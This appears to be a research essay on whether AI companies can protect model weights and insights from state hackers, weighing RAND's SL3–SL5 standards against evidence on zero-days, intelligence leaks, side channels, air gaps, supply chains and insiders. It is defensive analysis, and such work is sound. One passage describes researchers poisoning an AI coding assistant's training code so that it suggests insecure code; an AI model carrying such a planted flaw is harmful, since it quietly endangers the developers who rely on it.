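The main answer to the pessimists' arithmetic is to put several barriers on every path. Suppose SL5's eight independent layers are weak, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each one. The chance of getting through all eight is 0.4 percent. An attacker who can try nine separate paths, each with eight such layers, still has only about a 3.5 percent chance of success.

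The argument for layered defence depends on the layers being independent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker can recruit an administrator who can switch off all eight layers, the total chance of success is at least 10 percent, however many layers the company adds. The same goes for a flaw in a chip that every layer uses. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and people who want to build SL5 is about how often such shared weaknesses exist, which a diagram of the defences can't settle.

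There is also some tension within the case for SL5. Lahav and Nevo say that leading states are often "decades ahead" of everyone else, and infer that these states probably have methods outsiders don't know about. If so, it is hard to be confident that a list of known measures would stop them. RAND responds by adding redundancy, so that an unknown method for defeating one layer still leaves the others. This works against a few unknown methods, but the more of them someone expects, the closer they should be to the view that no defense would hold.

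Sella Nevo makes the fullest public case for starting the work now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both "fully utilize and defend" frontier AI against such an operation. Doing both is the hard part, since anyone can protect a model by locking the only copy in a vault and never running it. Nevo doesn't expect companies to solve this alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

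Nevo proposes that the US government fund small pilot facilities for running finished models, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and insiders' login details. These tests would find weaknesses and produce evidence the debate lacks, because these agencies are among the few organisations that could imitate a top-priority attacker.

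The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, takes a similar position. In a talk on data centres, its co-lead, Thiergart (2025, in *Security*), called SL5 "really, really hard" and thought the work was probably about three years late but could still succeed. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would require industry and government to work together. But normal government methods don't fit the industry well, because security clearances take too long, many key staff aren't US citizens, and strict division of information would reduce productivity too much. It was also unclear whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

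In the task force's 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues also admit they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without new government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. They want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo likewise argues for having the option, since developing the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. This argument is sensible even for someone who doubts that a state would attempt such an attack, as long as the option is cheap enough.

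*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on more than 100 interviews, including some with former hackers who ran state campaigns. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the research also included a tour of a data centre with former US special forces personnel and accounts of two attacks. In one, intellectual property was stolen from a top US company's AI data centre, and the other could have shut a similar site for months. This evidence supports the claim that existing sites are inadequate, but it does little to show whether a better one would withstand an attack. Readers also can't check the incidents because TIME doesn't name the companies.

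RAND has since become more optimistic about one part of the problem, securing inference (running a finished model). Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would use data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. RAND says the facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies".

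RAND's design works only if the software stays fixed, few people can enter and connections are very limited. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that trains new models every month and serves millions of customers couldn't work under these limits. The 2024 verdict therefore no longer applies to running a finished model under tight restrictions, but the design doesn't solve the problem of doing research at SL5. It is also still a design, and it hasn't been tested against a top-priority operation.

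### The case for thorough commercial security

No named expert appears to have argued in print that the SL3 measures would stop every state. RAND's 2024 report mentions the claim in half a sentence and doesn't record the reasons for it. The best case for it has to draw on what experienced officials have said about less extreme situations.

States often succeed because their targets neglected basic security. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of more than 21 million personnel records. Hayden called it legitimate Chinese state espionage and blamed poor cyber hygiene, according to Route Fifty's *Hayden* (2016). He also said that, as NSA director, he would have done the same to a Chinese database "in a heartbeat". If most state successes are like this one, a company that fixes its basic security removes most of the danger.

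People may also overestimate what attackers can do. Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accused security companies of playing up hackers' abilities to sell their products. In a speech covered by Information Age's *Are cyber security firms playing up hackers' abilities?*, he compared this to "medieval witchcraft", with vendors offering magic amulets against enemies nobody else can understand. The centre is part of GCHQ, so it had access to secret reporting and did not sell security products.

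Exotic methods have practical drawbacks too. A tool for crossing one air gap may be useless against another. A zero-day can stop working once someone notices it, and RAND points out that each use risks exposing a flaw that the service could have used in several other operations. A service with other important targets may save its best tools for them.

SL3 also requires far more than most companies do. It includes approval by several people for sensitive access to the weights, sweeps of the premises for hidden devices, decoy systems to catch intruders, and test attacks by an elite outside team that sees the design and code. Dean expected leading US start-ups to stay at about SL2 for weights until 2026. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or getting to SL3, with some behind. Someone who trusts SL3 can therefore agree with everyone else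 that a state could have stolen these companies' weights at the time.

None of the officials made the stronger claim that good basic security would defeat a top-priority operation. Levy was talking about vendors and the public, and Hayden about an agency that lacked basic security. The personnel records theft shows how China got in, but not what else it would have tried if the agency had been well protected.

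RAND put each defence on its list at the lowest level whose attackers had a feasibility score above 1 for the matching attack, so SL3 has no measures aimed specifically at attacks that only states can carry out. SL3 is enough only if these attacks don't work on a careful company, states wouldn't use them, or the general measures would stop them anyway. Each of these is possible but needs its own evidence.

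### What "secure against a state" means

Some of the disagreement is about words. The following standards all sound like protection against a leading state:

| Standard | Attacker | Required result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | The system "can likely thwart" most of them | None given |
| RAND's SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | It "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them | None given |
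| Dean's level 5 for weights | OC5 | 95 percent chance of preventing theft | An attempt of under two months |
| Dean's level 5 for insights | OC5 | 95 percent chance of leaking no more than 1 KB of the most important 10 KB | Information from the last month |
| An informal meaning of "state-proof" | OC5 | 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing theft | Two years |

A company with a 70 percent chance of keeping its weights for two years against an OC5 operation seems to meet RAND's SL5 definition, because it would thwart most such operations. It fails the informal two-year test. If the risk is the same in every two-month period, the company has about a 97 percent chance of getting through any one of them, so it passes Dean's test. People using different tests could therefore agree on all the facts about this company and still disagree about whether it is secure against a state.

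The result changes if the risk isn't spread evenly. If there is a 30 percent chance that the service already has a working method, and it otherwise cannot succeed, the company's chance of surviving two months is also 70 percent, and it fails Dean's test badly. If the service instead needs a year to place an agent before it can steal anything, the first two months are safe and passing Dean's test means very little.

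RAND's wording for SL5 leaves even more room for disagreement. A plausible claim can be wrong, so even an expert who thinks the SL5 measures would probably fail could accept the definition. Other people tend to drop RAND's qualifications. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, leaving out "be claimed to" and "most". Lahav and Nevo told their audience that SL5 is what a company would need "to be secure against China". That is a fair summary for a short talk, but it makes a hedged goal sound almost like a promise.

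"Top-priority" is ambiguous too. RAND means the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most. Some people take it to mean one of the highest priorities of the entire state, alongside the survival of the government. An effort on that scale could cost far more than RAND's limit of $1 billion and might include open force. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Someone who says that nothing would stop a state may be imagining an attacker well above OC5, and could be right about that attacker without contradicting anyone who wants to build SL5.

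Experts also have different systems in mind. A model on an isolated network that a few officials use is much easier to protect than one that serves customers and changes every week. RAND's SL5 list exempts production use from complete isolation, so even the SL5 label covers both kinds of system. Before two experts compare their estimates, they need to agree on the attacker's budget, the time period, the acceptable chance of theft and what people must still be able to do with the model.

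### The facts that would change people's minds

Part of the disagreement is about how much capability intelligence services are hiding, and clearer definitions wouldn't settle that. If services are only slightly ahead of public knowledge, SL3 looks better, because defenders know about most of the attacks they could face. If services are decades ahead in several fields at once, even eight layers may share a weakness that no defender has thought of.

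Experts also disagree about whether particular methods, such as reading secrets from radio emissions, work on a target that has prepared for them. Tests on real equipment could narrow this disagreement, at least.

An intelligence service may choose not to use all its capabilities. The case for SL3 depends heavily on this restraint, which could weaken as AI becomes more valuable. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research, where a stolen model could help the thief build better ones. A service that has been saving its best tools for an important target might use them against such a company.

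AI could also change the answers while experts are still arguing about them. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools quickly, while defenders must first evaluate them, get approval and coordinate. If AI makes zero-days cheap, services will have less reason to save them, which will remove one of the main arguments for SL3. But Nevo also wants better tools for rewriting insecure software and proving it correct, and Dean's scenario relies on superhuman AI surveillance to protect algorithmic insights at level 5 in 2028. If defenders get such tools first, they may be able to afford a level of security that was impossible in 2024.

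## Does the public record understate secret capability?

The public record of state hacking contains only the operations that somebody noticed and chose to describe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that people who judge capability from detected operations alone will underestimate it. It also assumed that intelligence services have attack methods missing from its own list of 38.

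Suppose states run 100 ordinary and 100 advanced operations in a year, and defenders eventually notice half the ordinary ones but only one in 20 of the advanced ones. The record then shows 50 ordinary operations and five advanced ones, so advanced methods seem to make up 9 percent of state hacking instead of half. Collecting more reports doesn't correct the figure, because the new reports have the same bias.

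The record is also out of date. According to RAND, most "advanced persistent threats" (well-resourced groups that break into a network and stay there) operate for years before anyone discovers them. An intrusion that defenders find in 2026 may therefore show what an intelligence service could do in 2021.

Secrecy hides rare methods much better than common ones. If defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing each use of a method, a service that uses it five times has a 59 percent chance of never being caught. After 50 uses, the chance is 0.5 percent. The argument from secrecy is therefore strongest for OC5 operations, because even the leading states run only a handful of them. It is weak for methods that services supposedly use every week.

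The officials testified about how many operations stay secret. Their testimony doesn't show that those operations were technically advanced, because a service can keep a stolen password secret as easily as a scientific discovery. Secrets that later came out are better evidence of what the services were hiding.

### What outsiders learned when secrets came out

In the late 1980s, academics published differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by studying how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. It could undermine most ciphers of the time. According to RAND, IBM had discovered the technique by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it then. The agency had used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted. For about 15 years, many outsiders wrongly suspected that the NSA had tampered with the design to weaken it,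 although RAND also reports an allegation that the agency wanted a key short enough to find by trying every possibility.

Lahav and Nevo base their claim that states are decades ahead partly on this case and partly on the long-secret use of radio emissions. They suggest extrapolating from what states could secretly do 30 or 40 years ago. But few academics worked on cryptography in 1974, so an agency with some good mathematicians could build a long lead. Far more people now look for flaws and publish them. Lahav and Nevo also chose two of the most striking examples, and a fair test would include fields where the agencies had no such lead. In 2008, for instance, academics showed publicly that weaknesses in MD5, a widely used method of fingerprinting data, could be used to forge security certificates. Outsiders therefore knew about the weakness, though RAND notes that nobody discovered until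 2012 that a long-running operation had used such weaknesses to forge a Microsoft certificate.

The papers that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 revealed more about the scale of US hacking than about its methods. Until then, the best-known US operation was Stuxnet, which The Hindu says came to light because of a technological error. A secret budget among Snowden's papers showed that the US carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011, which outsiders learned only through the leak, roughly two years later. Nearly three-quarters of those operations were against top-priority targets, according to the Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*.

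The count of 231 offensive operations probably leaves out most spying, because US rules defined offensive operations as those that manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or systems, and called quiet access "exploitation". A separate $652 million programme called GENIE had implants, or hidden malicious code, active on 68,975 machines in 2011. GENIE is more relevant than the 231 operations to a company worried about theft, but the published figures don't show how many thefts it made possible.

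Two later leaks exposed the tools themselves. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The agency had used one of them, EternalBlue, to exploit a flaw in Windows for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. During that time, even people who installed every Windows update had no way to know about the flaw. Former employees called the intelligence EternalBlue produced "unreal". The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. Two months later criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry attack to hundreds of thousands of computers.

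WikiLeaks published the second set, the CIA's tools, in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. RAND cites a press report that the CIA had zero-days giving it access to the main phone and computer operating systems, several makes of router and the leading web browsers. According to TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor*, a CIA employee had taken at least 180 GB of data in the spring of 2016. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, a release by the Office of Senator Wyden, quotes the agency's own review as admitting that if a state had stolen the tools and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Even one of the world's leading intelligence services learned that its own tools had been stolen only because the thief chose to make them public.

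At least one NSA tool reached a rival long before the public heard of it. Microsoft had attributed a Windows exploit to APT31, a Chinese group, and outsiders assumed the group had written it. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) showed that it was a copy of an exploit called EpMe. EpMe dated from 2013 or earlier and belonged to the Equation Group, which researchers believe is an NSA hacking unit. APT31 made its copy in 2014 and used it from at least 2015 until Lockheed Martin's security team caught it and Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the original a month later, but nobody announced the match for nearly four years. Itkin and Cohen found no earlier public mention of EpMe or three related tools, although all four were in the leaked archive.

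A second Chinese group, Buckeye, used a version of an NSA backdoor from March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Symantec's *Buckeye* suggests that the group may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. Defenders who worry only about Chinese hackers may therefore still face American methods.

In a more recent case, Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on iPhones belonging to staff at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky announced the discovery in 2023, but the oldest traces of infection dated from 2019, so the attackers had gone unnoticed for about four years. They did so even though Kaspersky's staff hunt spyware professionally and many people considered an updated iPhone one of the hardest devices to break into. Kaspersky did not say which government, if any, was responsible.

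The gap lasted about 15 years for differential cryptanalysis but only one to five years for most of the newer cases, partly because a secret from 2013 hasn't had time to last for decades. But if the NSA had relied on 20-year-old secret tools, they would probably have leaked too. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, allegedly took virtually the agency's entire library of hacking tools, and former officials say the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to ones Martin had. For software, then, the evidence supports a lead of several years better than a lead of decades. The leaks are much weaker evidence about radio emissions or planted agents, which would not appear in a library of hacking tools.

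### How long a zero-day stays secret

A service can only build up a stock of zero-days if other people don't keep finding the same flaws. RAND studied this in 2017 using flaws from an anonymous research group it called BUSBY, some of whose members had worked for states. Federal Times reports that the data covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, and that 40 percent were still unknown to the public. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* puts the unknown share at over half.

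Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* distinguishes a flaw's longevity, the time until the public learns of it, from the collision rate, the percentage of flaws that others independently find and disclose in a given period. The average longevity was 6.9 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. RAND's 2024 report gives a median of five years, lower than the average because a few flaws last a very long time.

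The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years* reports that flaws are likely to survive for between 5.39 and 8.84 years. That range must describe the uncertainty about the average, since at least half of the individual flaws fall outside it. The study it covers also found no characteristic that predicted which flaws would become public sooner, so a service can't easily tell which of its zero-days are safe to keep for later.

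RAND's collision rate was low, about 5.7 percent a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the flaws in their data had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Herr and Ablon discussed the question that year on a security conference panel, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Much of the difference comes from the flaws each team studied. Herr and coauthors looked at flaws that people had reported to the makers of widely used software such as Chrome and Android. Many people examine that software with similar automated tools, so they often find the same flaws. These records also exclude flaws that only a secret service knows about, because they contain only flaws that someone reported. BUSBY's flaws came from specialists who wanted working exploits and had good reason to keep quiet.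 Those flaws are probably closer to what an intelligence service holds, but they come from a single group.

The estimates also depend on the method of calculation. If a quarter of flaws become public within 1.51 years, the average risk in that period is about 17 percent a year, which is close to the higher estimate and three times RAND's collision rate. RAND calculated longevity by following flaws from their discovery, and the collision rate by checking how much of a stock became public in a given period. A stock contains many older flaws that have already survived the risky early years, which may explain some of the gap between RAND's collision rate and the 17 percent figure.

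Neither study measures whether a rival has secretly found the same flaw, which is what a spy agency would most like to know. By RAND's measure, for example, the EpMe flaw remained secret until 2017, but a Chinese group had been using it since at least 2015. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticizes the RAND study for this omission and warns that its data are few and perhaps unusual.

The dispute matters less to defenders than it seems to, because either estimate would leave services with secret zero-days after five years. A stock of 50 would shrink to about 37 at a loss of 5.7 percent a year, or to about 16 at a loss of 20 percent. Services can also replace the ones they lose. Federal Times reported that the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days.

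### How many zero-days defenders catch

Google's threat researchers publish a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before a fix was available. The latest report, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 for 2025. The totals have stayed between 60 and 100 for five years.

| Zero-days detected in attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 100 | 78 | 90 |
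| Chinese state-linked espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Flaws in mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |

These totals are minimums. If defenders detect half of all zero-days in use, the true figure for 2025 was 180, and if they detect a tenth, it was 900. Charrier and colleagues think they probably undercount zero-days in edge devices, the routers and security appliances where a company's network meets the internet, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders. They found 14 in 2025. State espionage groups especially favor these devices as targets, so the undercount probably hides state operations more than criminal ones.

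Even a fall in the numbers is hard to interpret. Browser flaws made up less than 10 percent of the 2025 total, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues attribute this to better browser security, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. A rise can also be misleading, because researchers recovered more complete exploit chains in 2025 than before, and some chains used three or more flaws to achieve one goal.

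For the first time, the researchers attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. Governments are major customers of these vendors, so the number attributed to state groups understates how many zero-days governments use. Because states can buy these tools, they no longer need great skill of their own to use a zero-day, and having one is a poor sign that an attacker belongs to the top grade.

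### Two zero-days or fifty

RAND's contrast between having two zero-days and having 50 suggests that a large stock lets an attacker break the monitoring software as well as the systems it watches. The attacker can also try another flaw if one stops working.

Suppose an attacker must break four different pieces of software, and each zero-day has a 5 percent chance of working on any given one. If the chances are independent, an attacker with two zero-days has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking all four. With 50 zero-days the chance is 73 percent, and for eight pieces of software it's still 53 percent. A real intelligence service would do better, because it would collect flaws in products its targets use.

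This weakens the case for layered defence when every layer is ordinary software. It doesn't apply to a guard who searches bags or to hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. So a company that expects to face 50 zero-days should spend less on a fifth software layer and more on layers that a software flaw can't bypass.

A stock of 50 is a plausible assumption for a leading state. The Snowden budget set aside $25.1 million in 2013 to buy software flaws from private sellers, in addition to those the NSA found itself. That would have bought 50 flaws at $500,000 each, a price well within the range RAND gives for later years. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, has said that the agency reports about 90 percent of the flaws it discovers to the software's makers. The remaining tenth could include the most useful ones, and the percentage alone isn't enough to work out how many flaws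 there were.

China's disclosure law gives its government a cheaper source of zero-days. According to RAND, the government must be told about a zero-day before the company that makes the product is, so it probably has access to most zero-days reported from China before a fix exists. The United States also keeps some flaws for its own use and has an official process for choosing them, but it can choose only from flaws that its agencies find or buy.

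The flaws that China gets this way are useful only briefly, because the maker usually hears about them too. If Chinese researchers reported 500 useful flaws a year, makers took 90 days to fix each one, and building an exploit took 22 days, the state could use each flaw for 68 days and would have about 93 usable zero-days at any time. If makers fixed each flaw in 30 days, it would have only about 11. Faster fixes would greatly reduce this supply but would not affect flaws that a service found itself and never reported.

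Many of these flaws stay useful to attackers after the fix comes out, because organisations are slow to install updates. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its public disclosure. A company that updates within days avoids most of that danger.

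The public record doesn't show how much China benefits from the law. Google attributed only about ten zero-days in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups. If the state receives hundreds, either its hackers use few of them or defenders miss most of the attacks, and we can't tell which from the public counts.

### Reasons for doubt

The leaks that revealed secret tools also showed that much of the work was ordinary. The Daily Herald article on the Snowden budget says US government malware "differs little in function" from malware that US officials attribute to China. EternalBlue at first crashed so many of its targets that NSA staff nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes. For a time, staff needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

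Staff were also in short supply. GENIE had 1,870 people, but in 2011 it made full use of only 8,448 of its 68,975 infected machines, or 12 percent. Breaking in was evidently easier than using the access. This is some reassurance for an organisation that an intelligence service regards as one target among thousands, but less for the target of a top-priority operation, because such an operation would get the staff it needed. The NSA was also already introducing an automated system to manage far more machines.

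The agencies' own security was sometimes poor. According to TechRadar, the CIA's review found that staff in its hacking unit shared administrator passwords and that the unit had no effective controls on removable media. Skill at breaking into other systems doesn't make an organisation good at everything. But pessimists can cite the same failures, because the CIA had strong reasons to protect its hacking tools and still lost them to one of its own employees.

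Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting strategic effects that theorists, journalists and US government sources expected. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to find enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. This is good evidence that insiders and commentators can overestimate cyber power. It is weaker evidence that they overestimate hackers' ability to steal information, because a thief who wants one file doesn't need to predict the effects on a whole country.

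People with security clearances know about operations that the public has never heard of, but what they know isn't a random sample either. Colleagues talk about operations that worked, while one that planners dropped because the target was too well defended may leave only a short note in a file. Suppose a service tries a method on 20 well-defended targets and succeeds three times. An officer who hears only about the three successes may conclude that the method works, even though its success rate was 15 percent. Secrecy rules make this worse because staff often learn only about their own projects. The intelligence veterans consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues called shielded rooms essential. Some may have been drawing on complete evidence and others on a few memorable cases.

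Some claims about hidden capability can't be checked. Lahav and Nevo told an audience that, according to people from the intelligence community, China directly employs over 100,000 state hackers. RAND cites a statement by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, that implied more than 175,000. Outsiders can't tell which number is more accurate, or how many of these people could take part in an advanced operation. RAND also lists badBIOS as malware that communicates across an air gap. The story came from one researcher in 2013, and nobody has independently confirmed that the malware existed.

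If experts accept such claims because nobody can refute them, their estimates of what states can do will only go up, since a failed search for attacks can always be taken as a sign of a better attacker. Planners can avoid this by asking what evidence they would expect if each claim were true. If services routinely used a certain method, some cases should have turned up by accident, through a leak or because a tool malfunctioned, as Stuxnet did. If a service is said to have used a method only three times, the lack of public cases is almost no evidence against the claim, and planners have to rely on tests or testimony.

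Ian Levy's complaint that security companies exaggerate to sell their products also applies to some of this evidence. Google, Symantec and Check Point, where Itkin and Cohen worked, all sell such products. Their incentive to exaggerate matters less when others can check the claim. Each flaw in Google's 2025 count has a public fix, and other researchers can compare EpMe's code with the Chinese copy. A vendor's statement that unnamed states have unstoppable tools deserves much less weight.

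Testimony from officials still has some value, and they can often make it more useful without revealing secrets. An official may be able to say whether a type of method usually worked or did so only occasionally, and whether the targets had good defences. Agreement among several officials is better evidence if they worked for different services or on different operations, because officials who all heard about the same success provide only one case.

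## Methods beyond ordinary network intrusion, where experts differ most

In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts from the intelligence community valued soundproofing and radio-shielded rooms more than those from traditional cybersecurity did. Their different experience may explain this. People who investigate network break-ins rely on logs and infected machines, and a microphone in the next office produces neither, so they could spend a whole career without seeing such an attack, however common it was. Intelligence staff are more likely to have worked in shielded buildings, so the measures seem normal to them, but they don't learn from working there how often the shielding stops an attack.

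The value of shielding also depends on what the company wants to protect. Suppose an attacker can pick up 1,000 bits per second from outside a building. At that speed, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, a kilobyte of notes about eight seconds, and a 256-bit key about a quarter of a second. Dean estimates that stealing insights takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, though Dean's figures of 1 KB and 2 TB a month differ by a factor of two billion. An expert could therefore consider shielding a waste of money for weights but necessary for insights, while holding the same view of what states can do.

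### Signals that leak from machines and rooms

Side-channel attacks work because a computer's power use, noise and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes. The US government has known about the problem since the Second World War, but RAND dates the first unclassified paper on it to 1985. In one operation, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

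Spies have also listened to conversations directly. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. An outside radio signal powered the device, and US intelligence didn't find it until 1952. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2004 case in which Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty.

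In each of these cases, the spies got a device into the room or very close to it. That is much easier in an embassy or a ministry, which has neighbours, visitors and builders, than at a data centre on its own guarded land. An AI company's offices, where researchers discuss their insights, may be more like the embassy, especially if other tenants share the building. These cases are therefore a better argument for shielding and soundproofing some offices than for shielding a data centre.

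The $3,000 experiment on decryption keys suggests that side-channel attacks have become cheap. In 2023, Joshua Harrison, Ehsan Toreini and Maryam Mehrnezhad showed that the sound of typing, recorded by a phone's microphone, can be used to identify passwords with high probability, at least in some circumstances. Other researchers have found that information can leak between programs that share a set of AI chips.

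These results depend on favourable conditions. Researchers can usually choose the machine, put their equipment in a good place and repeat the measurement until it works. In a large data centre, thousands of machines run at once behind walls and a fence. The attack on AI chips works only if the attacker's program shares the hardware, and RAND's SL3 list rules out running other organisations' programs on the machines that hold the weights. The SL4 list also bans phones and other digital devices from the area.

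A state could still get a sensor inside with an employee's help or by hiding it in equipment. But the side-channel attack's chance of success would then depend on first getting the sensor inside.

This is one reason experts find side channels hard to score. Researchers have published thousands of papers on laboratory attacks, but there is very little public data on real ones. A 1988 US Navy manual said that foreign governments continually tried to exploit emissions from US facilities, but we can't infer from this how often they succeeded. A result from one building may not apply to another with thicker walls or different machines. AI chips add to the uncertainty. RAND considered them more vulnerable than older kinds of chip, but in 2024 side-channel attacks designed for AI models were still at an early stage.

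A company can settle part of the question for its own site by measuring what a good receiver picks up at the fence. A clear signal would be a strong reason to add shielding. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that shielding is unnecessary, since a state may have a better receiver than the testers.

### Crossing an air gap

To steal data from an isolated network, an attacker has to get malicious code in and the data out. RAND cites a report in which the security company ESET identified 17 sets of malware from a 15-year period that were designed to do this with USB devices. ESET suspected state involvement in every case. Many of the programs had run for years before anyone detected them, and almost half could start automatically when someone plugged in the device.

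Attackers also benefit from carelessness. In 2008, malicious code called Agent.btz got into US Department of Defense computers from a USB device that someone had found in a car park at a base in the Middle East. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks, which are supposed to have no contact with the internet, had about 300 unintended communications a year. It is unclear from the report whether that figure is for each network or for all of them together. If it is the total for 300 networks, each averages only one a year. An attacker can use such a connection only if their code is already inside the network and ready.

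Stuxnet, which reportedly got into Natanz on a USB drive, is the best public evidence that a determined state can reach a guarded, isolated site. But its operators wanted to sabotage the plant, so they mainly needed to get code in. Someone stealing a model's weights also has to get terabytes out past any limits on outgoing data.

Researchers have found several ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a USB drive. Malicious code can send ultrasound through its speakers, or make a data cable or the memory act as a weak radio transmitter. These methods don't help an attacker get in, because they need code that is already on the machine. They also need a receiver within range. A company can remove the speakers, as RAND's SL5 list requires, but a computer can't work without memory. Shielding can weaken a signal whose source the company can't remove, which is one of the better arguments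 for shielding a data centre as well as offices.

Experts may also disagree because they have different air gaps in mind. RAND's description of this attack vector assumes an isolated network where people often move data on USB sticks and similar devices. In the SL5 list, data rarely leaves the isolated network, several people must approve each transfer, and the disc or drive can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. An expert could think a top-priority operation has a good chance of crossing the first kind of gap without expecting it to cross the second.

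Even the stricter kind of isolated network has openings. A small disc can carry a key or an algorithmic insight, and a company that trains models has to keep bringing in new software and data. Very few people have tried to attack such a network, and those who did so for a government are unlikely to publish their results. ESET's 17 cases don't give a success rate either, because nobody has counted the sites that the same malware failed to reach.

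### Tampered products and suppliers

In a supply chain attack, the target itself installs the attacker's code or hardware. Attackers who tampered with one SolarWinds product reached many well-defended organisations. According to RAND, one of them was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect other parts of the US government.

Free software offers similar opportunities. In 2024, developers discovered that someone had put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use. In another case, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, and took sensitive data from infected machines.

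The 2026 panel agreed fairly well about software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that software supply chain attacks scored highly for every grade of attacker, while the experts thought tampering with hardware was much harder for amateurs and lone professionals. The experts therefore probably disagree about states more over hardware, where documented cases are rarer and older.

The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. The company's customers were governments that bought the machines specifically to protect secrets. Press reports in 2015 alleged that an NSA unit had intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's state telecoms company, planted malicious code in it and sent it on.

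Guards and fences do little against equipment compromised before delivery, because the company ordered it and will let it in. RAND's SL4 list calls for an audit of the code in all hardware, and describes network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. At SL5, a company may only use hardware that it makes itself or that highly reliable sources, such as the national security community, recommend. Almost no company can make all its own hardware, so in practice companies would need a government's help to choose suppliers.

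An isolated network gives some protection against tampered products, because malicious code that arrives in one still has to get the data out, just as code from a USB drive does. The spies behind Crypto AG didn't have to get the data out, because the customers transmitted the messages themselves. The closest parallel for an AI company would be sending weights between data centres using encryption from a compromised supplier.

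Laboratory work suggests that AI coding assistants belong on the list of suppliers too. In 2021, Roei Schuster and colleagues added files to the code used to train such an assistant and got it to suggest insecure code in situations they had chosen. The assistant's overall accuracy did not suffer, so users would have had little reason to distrust it. The researchers didn't test whether a company's reviewers would notice the bad suggestions, or whether an attacker could use them to steal something.

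The likelihood of a supply chain attack is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many products contain undiscovered weaknesses. A deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake, so finding one may not show whether a state put it there. The odds also depend on what a company buys and from whom, so two experts who imagine different purchases can reasonably give different answers.

### People with access

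An intelligence service can also bribe, threaten or befriend someone who already works for the company, or help its own agent get hired. A conversation at a conference may be enough if the service wants an insight.

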